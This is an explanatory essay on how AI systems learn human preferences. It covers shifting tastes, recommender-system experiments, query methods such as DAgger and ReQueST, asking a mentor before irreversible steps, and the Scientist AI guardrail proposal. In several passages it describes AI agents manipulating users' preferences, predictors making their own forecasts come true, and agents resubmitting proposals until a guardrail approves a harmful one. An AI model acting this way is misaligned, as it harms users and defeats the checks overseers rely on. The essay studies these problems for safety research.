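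Using Ana's original taste stops the robot from serving noodles, but that taste is just whatever she had when the robot learned her reward. If that was at the end of a winter of noodles, the robot will keep serving them, and if she starts to tire of them, it will try to make her like them again. Relearning her reward every few months may not help, because she will keep asking for noodles. Serving an original wish can also make someone miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates it.

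Other objectives are meant to limit the robot's influence directly. One scores each night by the taste Ana would have had without the robot. Her tastes can still mature, but the robot gets no credit for helping her develop better ones. A stricter version forbids any policy that alters the course of her tastes. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only option left was to do nothing, and the same rule would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot pointless.

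An agent that plans only one step ahead would never start on the noodles, since a varied dinner scores 6 tonight and noodles score 2. But short-sighted systems cause other kinds of harm. A misleading headline wins a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, and a system that ignores the future can't take that loss of trust into account.

Under the most cautious objective, the agent's policy must score at least as well as doing nothing by every taste the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be improved by one taste without getting worse by another. In Ana's case, the robot's menu must score at least 150 points, the score for sandwiches, by both tastes. Six nights of noodles and 24 varied dinners score 156 by her original taste and exactly 150 by the acquired one, so that menu passes. A menu with seven nights of noodles also passes.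 This is odd because the noodles serve a taste that Ana doesn't have and would never get without the robot. If her sandwiches scored 5.5 points a night, slightly more than they do now, no menu would pass and the robot couldn't cook at all.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution. Developers can either restrict an agent to giving help that nobody could object to, which may leave it with little to do, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

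### What recommender systems do to people

Bob and the poet are invented examples, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. The best real evidence comes from recommender systems, which infer what people want from clicks and viewing times and then select what to show them next.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which American users of the social network X were paid to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The feed was either X's algorithmic one or a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts the user already followed. About 1,200 of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those of them who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider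 important. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.8 to 13. Their party loyalties did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had started with it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they went on following them. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who had tried the algorithm would afterwards have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts there than those who hadn't. (People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from others. The researchers allowed for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.)

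This matters for learning from records because the list of accounts someone follows on X partly reflects what an earlier algorithm did, even though it looks like a record of their own preferences. The experiment shows that influence can last after its source is gone. It does not show that the algorithm shifted people's opinions because the new ones were easier to satisfy, as in the noodle example.

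But a rise in clicks doesn't always mean that people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. In 2022 the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of randomly chosen users, stopping for each user once they had received one.

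Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the chosen users in the week of the campaign, though fewer than a fifth of them received a reminder. Eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher than in the comparison group. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, and that these people's response to the reminders revealed this. The system then adjusted what it showed them, including more videos about games and anime. If Luo and colleagues are right, the system learned about a taste these users already had, so in the dynamic-reward model its estimate of θ changed but θ did not.

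A platform that sees only the extra viewing can't easily tell whether it helped people discover what they like or changed what they like. In either case, people may not have been glad to be awake at 3 a.m.

Survey answers suggest that clicks are a rather poor guide to what people want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in 2023. They collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users rated the algorithm's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall. They rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those posts were much angrier. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

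Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching people's interests matched them according to those people. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. These are Meta's own figures, but it had little reason to understate the accuracy of its old rules, except to make the new model look better.

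### Options that nobody has had

An agent with abilities that people lack will have options no person has ever had, so no past choice shows directly how anyone feels about them. But people's feelings about new options can often be inferred from what they already care about. De Font-Reaulx writes that he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so nothing he has done shows that he would mind one. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would mind. A scorpion threatens people's health, and nearly everyone cares about their health.

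His general claim is that people value most things as means to deeper ends, so a learner who knows the ends can work out the value of something new. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each Impact term is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −50 to her, her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, and she gets no pleasure from the injection. Being vaccinated is then worth 0 + (0.10 − 0.04) × 50 = 3.

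A system that watches Miriam could learn that being vaccinated is worth 3 to her without learning why. If someone then invented a nasal spray that cut her risk of flu to 2%, the spray would be worth 4 to her, but the system would give it no value and book the injection. It would still send her for injections if that strain of flu died out. De Font-Reaulx argues that representing everything she values by a single utility function, and treating that as her reward, loses the difference between ends and means.

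A reward function need not have this flaw. One that gave −50 for flu and nothing for the vaccine would handle the spray correctly, provided the system also knew how the vaccine and the spray affect the risk of flu. De Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning has the tools for this. But as with the man at the drinks machine, the system may not be able to tell from choices alone which outcomes should carry the reward.

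This kind of reasoning works best when a new outcome affects something people care about deeply and offers few benefits. De Font-Reaulx applies it to unprecedented catastrophes, which would destroy much of what people already value. The argument is persuasive there. A system doesn't need examples of people fleeing a particular disaster to predict that people would want to avoid it.

Harder cases arise when a new option forces a trade-off between two of a person's ends. Suppose a future system could erase chosen memories. Ana's father has died after a year of painful illness, and the memory of that year torments her. She wants to suffer less, but she also wants to know the truth about her life. Suppose relief is worth 10 to her, and everything she has done is consistent with those memories being worth anything from 5 to 20. Erasing them is then worth between −10 and 5.

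One response is that there is a right answer and the learner only needs a better account of Ana's ends. De Font-Reaulx defines someone's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. By contrast, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Read strictly, his proposal implies that Ana has no preference about erasing memories until she has to make a choice about it. Economists have mostly not followed him, and it would be strange if people had no preferences about things they had never faced.

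### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have found another reason to doubt that Ana already has an answer. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people ranked the same options differently when researchers asked in ways that should have been equivalent. Kanwal and Tran mention the best-known kind of case, in which people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings.

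This is a problem for de Font-Reaulx's definition. Suppose Ana would accept an option described as "freedom from a painful year" but refuse the same option described as "losing your last year with your father". The definition then gives two answers, and no record of her past could show which is correct. An agent that made the offer would choose the description, and so would help determine her reply.

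The experiments don't show that people construct all their preferences on the spot. Kanwal and Tran describe layers of preferences, from short-term wants to fairly stable values such as security and achievement. They also report that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Ana's view of memory erasure may well be weak and uncertain, whereas her view of scorpions is firm.

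Perhaps she could find out by trying it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper, argues that people often need experience to discover what they value, and that the pattern of their experience affects what they can learn. Someone who has only had coffee and cake together may not know which she enjoys. A recommender system, or anyone else who arranges people's experiences, therefore affects which preferences they discover.

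Trying the memory eraser won't help Ana much in judging it, because afterwards she would no longer know what she had lost. She might cheerfully say she was glad she did it, as the Ana who has learned to love noodles would. The eraser changes the person who has to judge it, so predicting her later approval would not settle whether the agent should have gone ahead.

### Norms and roles

A third position is that the agent's conduct shouldn't depend entirely on Ana's preferences. A house-sitter can know that reading the owner's diary is out of bounds without knowing how the owner feels about every drawer, because the role has limits that most house-sitters understand. Doctors likewise need a patient's informed consent, even for treatments that nobody has invented yet. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists also distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or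 illness, a distinction that an agent that simply maximised Ana's approval would have no reason to make.

Carroll and colleagues remark that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Norms like these may partly explain this, because they can guide an agent even when the value of an option is undetermined.

Norms have gaps too, because people developed them for helpers with human abilities. There is no settled role for something that can edit memories. Norms also change. In the 1950s many doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a system that had learned medical ethics from their records might do the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's historical preferences will become increasingly out of date. If many people used them, such systems could slow changes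 in society's values by anchoring users to older ones.

Extrapolating from people's deeper goals seems good enough for the scorpion and catastrophe cases. For the memory eraser, requiring consent is probably better. The system would tell Ana what it can do and leave her memories alone unless she asked, though its wording might still influence her answer.

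## How much can a few well-chosen questions to people repair?

Asking Ana before touching her memories is a *query*, a request to a person for a label, a comparison, a demonstration or a decision in a case the learner has chosen. Queries can also fill gaps in a record. The record of a year of laundry doesn't show whether Ana hangs up her jumpers to stop them shrinking or to keep fluff out of the machine. The robot could find out in a few seconds by asking whether she would tumble-dry a jumper in a bag that catches the fluff.

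How much a question helps depends on the case it asks about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that passive data cannot separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and they recommend targeted interventions when collecting preferences. For example, recorded pairs of answers seldom set truthfulness against instruction-following, because the two usually go together. A learner that writes its own pairs can set them against each other in every comparison, which makes each one informative even if the record contains no such pair.

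But answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary Ana, who wants tiny jumpers and is bad at getting what she wants, would also say no if asked whether to use the dryer. Questions help only if the learner can assume that people's answers usually reflect what they want. That assumption is fairly safe for questions about laundry, but less so when a man tells his friends he is giving up coffee.

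### Asking what to do next

The best-known way to ask about actions is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues designed to deal with compounding error. For the robot in the hallway, it would work like this:

1. Ana carries the basket down the hallway a few times, and the robot trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The robot carries the basket using that policy and records every state it reaches, including those near the wall.
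3. Ana labels each of these states with the action she would have taken.
4. The robot adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the robot keeps the policy that did best in validation. Ana can also do some of the steering in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't keep the robot stuck in one place.

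With enough rounds, some policy in the series satisfies, apart from a constant,

extra cost ≤ u·H·ε

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the states the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if Ana takes over right afterwards. If she needs two more steps to get back to the middle, u is about 3. With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is then about 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200, compared with about 5 and 20 for a plain clone in the worst case.

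This improvement depends on Ana being able to recover. If the hallway has an open stairwell, one wrong step may ruin the rest of the trip. In that case u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. A policy trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to get out.

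Fifteen rounds of the racing game took about 15,000 labels, far more than a few questions. The kart also had to keep making mistakes to reach the states that needed labels. Those mistakes were harmless because the game puts the kart back on the track, but training a real car this way on a mountain road would be dangerous.

de Haan and colleagues need far fewer labels because they ask only about cases that distinguish between possible causes. Their driving policy had confused the brake light with a reason to brake. Each visible feature either affects the driver's choice or doesn't, so n features give 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The researchers train a single network with a random selection of features switched off each time, and tell it which ones are on. Changing the selection then gives a policy for any graph, such as one that uses the pedestrian and ignores the light.

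A mixture of these policies then acts for a while to collect states, and the expert labels only the states where the policies disagree most. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. A policy that relies on the light keeps going, while one that relies on the pedestrian brakes, so the expert's answer is strong evidence against one of them. The method gives each feature a weight based on how well the policies that use it match the expert's answers, so it doesn't have to test every graph separately. There are already 16,384 graphs with 14 features, and more than a billion with 30.

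The method found the right features for the car on the hill and the hopping robot. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping task to reach similar rewards. De Haan and colleagues ran one of their tests on the hill task with only 20 queries. Their policies still performed somewhat worse than a clone trained without the misleading feature.

Asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games. The researchers believe this is because agreement with the expert's actions only imperfectly predicts the score. Running the candidate policies and comparing their total rewards worked better, but a system still learning what people value has no such rewards to compare. The method also needs inputs that describe separate things. When the researchers scrambled the three inputs of the hill task so that each mixed several features, the score after 20 queries fell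 from −140 to −165.

### Asking for a demonstration somewhere else

Labels for actions improve a policy, but they don't necessarily show which reward explains those actions. The man at the swapped drinks machine revealed his reward by acting under a second set of dynamics. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates.

The learner first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain. If Ana has already done her washing in several houses with hot dryers, the learner would gain much more from seeing her do it in a house with a gentle dryer than in another with a hot one.

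Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the learner's worst loss in any of the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Adding environments lengthens the first phase but does not slow this rate.

They tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The proof doesn't cover this result because the learner skipped the method's first phase. The version with the first phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

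The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. So a demonstration can be useful even when the task is impossible.

In another test, all the environments revealed the same information, so choosing among them gave no advantage. Also, no number of demonstrations can remove the error that comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. If every dryer Ana can use shrinks wool, the robot will never see what she would do with a gentle one.

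The experiments used simulated experts in small worlds. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how reliably the expert chooses. The approach makes most sense where changing the environment takes little effort compared with the demand on an expert's time. A driving simulator can make the road icy in a moment, but rebuilding Ana's laundry room for each question would be impractical.

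### Asking about recorded and imagined cases

A person can compare two recordings without anyone having to act again. To choose which pair to show, Shin and colleagues train several reward functions from different random starting points. If a fraction p of these functions scores the first recording higher, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when they split evenly. The person judges the pair with the most disagreement, and the reward functions are then trained on the answer.

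This worked well in mazes. In a small maze, the chosen questions produced a policy that performed 93.5% as well as one trained on the true reward, compared with 78.2% for random questions. In a larger maze, the figures were 86.4% and 71.6%. But random questions did better on a traffic-merging task (110.1% against 89.0%). All these figures are averages of only three runs.

A program that knew the true reward answered most of the questions. In a pilot study with six people, the best policy trained on their answers scored 122.6 in the larger maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. In another test, the robot had to learn to avoid an area in the middle of the maze. After 25 chosen comparisons and no new trips, it took a longer route around the area.

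A fixed set of recordings can't supply a comparison involving something nobody has done. To get around this, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which the learner uses a model of the environment's dynamics to generate short imaginary episodes, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

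They illustrate this with a runaway train. In most training cases, one of the two tracks is empty, or fewer people are on the train's current track than on the other. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who thinks it wrong to divert the train towards anybody would give the same answers in these cases. ReQueST presents a rarer case, in which several people are on the current track and one is on the other.

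It generates four kinds of episode:

- Episodes on which several learned reward functions disagree, because the answer is likely to change the estimate.
- Episodes with the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favours.
- Episodes with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the learner has the right idea of what is unsafe.
- Episodes unlike any that the person has already labelled.

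The second kind might have caught the fault in Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, by showing someone an imaginary spoon moving past the patient's face before a real one did. (It might not have been a complete cure. Fifty rounds of comparisons on the robots' real behaviour did not solve the problem.)

To create each episode τ, ReQueST maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

J measures how useful the episode is expected to be as a question, and p(τ) is the episode's probability under the dynamics model. If λ is zero, the episodes can become too strange for people to understand, but if it is too large, they are too ordinary to reveal anything new.

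Reddy and colleagues tested their method on a simple navigation task, with simulated users answering all the questions. The learned reward model detected every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The earlier methods they adapted for comparison detected no unsafe states, and agents trained with them failed 75% of the time.

In these experiments, the model of the dynamics came from random actions in the training environment, which would be dangerous with a real car. Reddy and colleagues suggest that safe demonstrations could replace them, but these contain few accidents, so the model might be least accurate about the cases that matter most.

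Questions about imagined outcomes also reveal only what people want, so they can't correct a robot's mistakes about what its actions will cause. The robot that thought the gentle cycle was too cool to shrink wool would show Ana an imaginary jumper coming out at full size. She would approve, and the real jumper would still shrink. Here it would be better to ask her which cycle she would use, because her answer draws on what she knows about wool as well as what she wants. If she doesn't know whether the gentle cycle shrinks wool, the robot should test it on an old wool sock.

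### Asking before an irreversible step

An agent can also ask for help while working. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how well this protects against *catastrophe*, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent can't observe how close it came to disaster, so it learns only from the mentor.

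The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so avoiding catastrophe is much harder than keeping the average risk low. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If an agent in situation x follows the mentor's answer for situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L·‖x − x′‖ from what it would be with the mentor's answer for x. Here L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.

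Even with this help, the first result is negative. For any agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps as its task gets longer, there are environments where catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would always avoid it.

A numerical version of the proof shows why. Suppose every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decided which of two buttons is safe, so an answer about one section doesn't help in any other. With L = 1, the wrong button causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 presses on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the sections, and in the others it presses the wrong button half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000.

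In this example, one question per section would be enough. But in the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions as the task gets longer.

The mentor in this example follows a rule that can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for a mentor whose rule belongs to a known family that standard methods can learn from examples. (Technically, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the family can fit.)

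The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight. At random moments, the agent asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of rules that gave a different answer. The rest of the time, it picks a rule according to the weights. It takes the action that rule recommends if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the task gets longer, the agent's added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

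*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in an environment that never resets and where their actions can have permanent effects. It begins with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help cannot tell which is which.

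Some earlier guarantees compare an agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, because nothing it can do there makes any difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. It splits the difference in two:

shortfall = (mentor on its own path − mentor's actions on the agent's path) + (mentor's actions − agent's actions, both on the agent's path)

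One part of the shortfall comes from having reached worse states, and the other from choosing worse actions in them. Plaut and colleagues prove that the kind of general guarantee against catastrophe their algorithm provides also keeps both parts small. The average shortfall per step goes to zero, and the agent asks questions on an ever smaller share of steps.

This is close to what safe transfer requires, since the agent's own actions determine which states it meets. But the number of questions may be enormous. The bound grows in proportion to

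T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring the other factors, an agent working for a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. This is an upper limit for the worst case, so a real agent might ask much less often.

The agent in this theory also starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to ask about the whole range of situations. This is a good argument for combining observation with questions. After a year of watching Ana, the robot would still need to ask about some things, but perhaps far fewer.

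### Getting a good answer in time

All these methods depend on people giving good answers about unfamiliar cases, but the experiments hardly test this. Most of them used programs with access to the right answers in place of people. The main exceptions are the kart experiment, in which a person steered, and the pilot study with six people.

Repeating a question helps only with some kinds of error. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first, and Ana is right nine times out of ten, with independent mistakes. If she gives the same answer three times, the odds that it is right are 729 to 1. But if she has misunderstood what the mesh bag does, she will give the same wrong answer every time. Nobody has enough experience with something like the memory eraser to be a reliable mentor, and Ana's answer may depend on how the question is worded.

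An agent that successfully learns from a mentor also inherits the mentor's mistakes. The guarantees in both papers by Plaut and colleagues limit only how much worse the agent does than the mentor. The 2024 paper suggests that if a task has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for it at all.

The learner also has to detect that a case is unfamiliar, and disagreement between several models is an unreliable sign of this. If every reward function for the feeding robot has learned to penalise x instead of |x|, they will all assign a high reward to a spoon behind the patient's head. ReQueST's other kinds of question help here because they don't depend on disagreement.

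Similarity is also hard to measure. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a measure based only on size will wrongly treat the two as nearly the same. A wool jumper and a cotton one can look identical to a camera, so the robot would not ask. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm needs to measure the distances between situations perfectly, which is like needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody knows how to build one.

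Finally, the questions have to be safe to ask. People can safely compare recordings, and they can safely judge imagined episodes once the learner has a model of the dynamics. But DAgger and the method of de Haan and colleagues let unfinished policies act to find out what to ask. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into.

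Asking for help at the moment of action assumes that the mentor can respond before anything goes wrong. A robot can leave a basket of wet jumpers on the floor until Ana gets home, but a car on a motorway can't wait for its driver to look up from a phone. People also get tired of questions. If the robot asks about half of what it does, Ana will probably start saying yes without reading the questions, and her answers will no longer protect her jumpers.

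## Can the learner only predict and leave acting to another system?

Some researchers would avoid the problems of an acting learner by building one that only predicts. It would learn from records and estimate probabilities when asked, and people or other systems would act. The most developed version of this idea is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

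The central component is a predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y|x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. For example, Ana could ask how likely a wool jumper is to shrink at 40 degrees. Training aims to make Q match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed set of records and a prior over possible explanations of the world. The prior favours short explanations by halving an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in its description.

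### Separating what people say from what is true

A language model trained to continue text learns to write what people write. If novels contain computers that beg people not to switch them off, the model learns to produce such pleas, and might come to act on them. To prevent this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proven results stay as facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. The plea becomes "In this novel, a computer begs people not to switch it off", which is true whether or not any real computer wants to stay on. The predictor has to explain why the author wrote the line, and is not rewarded for continuing in the same voice.

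The truth of a claim is a separate, unobserved variable that may help explain why someone made it. Suppose the probability that the dryer shrinks wool is 0.5, and Ana's neighbour would say that it does with probability 0.8 if this is true and 0.1 if it is false. Once he says so, the probability that the dryer shrinks wool rises to 0.89. A shop that sells drying racks might make the same claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, so its advertisement should not change the probability.

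Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn such facts because one fact can explain thousands of labels, complaints and warnings more briefly than separate explanations could. This is an assumption they want researchers to test.

The method treats values the same way. "Red is the best colour" becomes evidence about what the speaker prefers, so the predictor could learn what Ana wants without adopting her wants. But rewriting the records adds no information, so if two motives could explain Ana's laundry before the rewriting, both still can afterwards.

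### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's results. He could predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A predictor rewarded for how its forecasts turn out might similarly learn to make them come true.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariance*, meaning that no part of training may depend on what a prediction causes after its release. The training records are fixed in advance. Developers may not even choose between versions of the predictor based on how well each version's forecasts did in use. Later events can go into the training data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary records.

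The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. It has to treat releasing an answer as an intervention that may change its estimates of the future but not of the past. The model that guessed which box held the prize lacked this rule, so it treated its own guess as evidence of where the prize was. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the rule by training on statements that contain do(x) and on small artificial cases where a prediction affects the outcome.

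Some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the predictor publishes a forecast of 2%, but a forecast of 90% would frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and raise the chance to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if published. The *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor, chooses between them using a written rule such as "release the less harmful one". The system still influences the world, but people can inspect the rule. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested another option, asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The predictor can't influence that hypothetical outcome, but its answer may be wrong once people see it.

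### From predictor to guardrail

The scaffold can also use the predictor as a *guardrail*, which checks an answer or action before it takes effect. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability with and without the release:

increase in risk = logit Q(H|do(release)) − logit Q(H|do(withhold))

Here logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the increase reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

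In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

An agent's proposed actions can go through the same check. The 2026 paper *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. A separate deployment layer compares the predicted consequences with preset limits. Depending on the result, the action goes ahead, waits for further checks or a person's approval, or is replaced by a safer one.

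### What the safety argument proves

A predictor that underestimated harm in just the wrong cases would let dangerous actions through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised, untrained predictors are grouped by their error on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

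The argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually makes 100 healthy users severely ill. For this to happen, the guardrail must wrongly approve the chatbot's reply at 100 critical moments per user. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

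They stress that this figure is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one misconception can cause thousands of mistakes, much as one wrong feature spoiled the feeding robot's reward. If one predictor in a million treated flattery as harmless and approved all 10,000 replies as a result, R would be at least about one in a million.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

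The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates. If the records would lead a perfect reasoner to underestimate a hazard, a predictor that makes the same mistake doesn't count as dangerous. A perfect predictor must be safe over its whole period of use, and checking each answer separately doesn't establish that. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of a one-in-a-million disaster, its probability would rise to about 2%.

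So far this is a design supported by theory. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it gives requirements for rewriting the data rather than a finished method. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the work would need a lot of engineering and more computing power over the next year or two. In the short term, he and his colleagues plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails. These may be useful, but the safety argument doesn't cover them, because it requires a predictor that did not start out as a language model trained on ordinary text.

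### Actions missing from the records

Suppose Ana's robot proposes to dry a jumper on the gentle cycle. The guardrail has to estimate the probability that the jumper shrinks given do(gentle cycle), and observation alone may not determine the effect of an action that nobody in the records took. A predictor trained on washing instructions and textile experiments would probably predict the result correctly anyway, but the effects of new technologies are harder to predict.

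Bengio and colleagues assume that future events follow mechanisms that operated in the past, such as the laws of physics. This allows the predictor to apply what it has learned to new actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the data reveal the right mechanism. They say their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

They answer that an honest predictor will be uncertain in such cases, and that its uncertainty should lead to refusal. Suppose two theories fit the records equally well, but one gives the jumper a 2% chance of shrinking and the other gives it 90%. A learner that settled on one theory might pick the first and approve the cycle. The predictor averages the two probabilities to get 46%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% refuses the cycle.

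This caution persists as misleading records accumulate, unlike the penalty for rarely recorded actions. A predictor that starts out uncertain whether smiling makes people happy or a hidden chemical causes both the smiling and the happiness stays uncertain as long as the records fit both theories equally well.

But the predictor's relative confidence in the two theories comes entirely from the prior. If the theory with the hidden chemical takes ten more bits to describe, it starts out 1,024 times less likely, and more records of faces and happiness will never change that ratio. The predictor would be almost certain that forced smiles work. Calibrated uncertainty therefore protects people only if the prior gives enough weight to the explanation in which acting is dangerous. The predictor must also find that explanation, and the 2025 proposal acknowledges that a search through possible theories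 can miss good ones. It suggests including all existing scientific theories as candidates.

The guardrail works only if refusing an action is also safe. Refusing is a reasonable cautious option for someone about to jump, but not for a car that needs to steer. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining carries risks need a separate analysis.

An agent might also keep submitting proposals until the guardrail approves a harmful one, which is likely to happen eventually even if the guardrail rarely makes mistakes. Under the 2025 proposal, the guardrail should be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The 2026 theorem does not cover questions designed to fool the predictor.

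### Who decides what counts as harm

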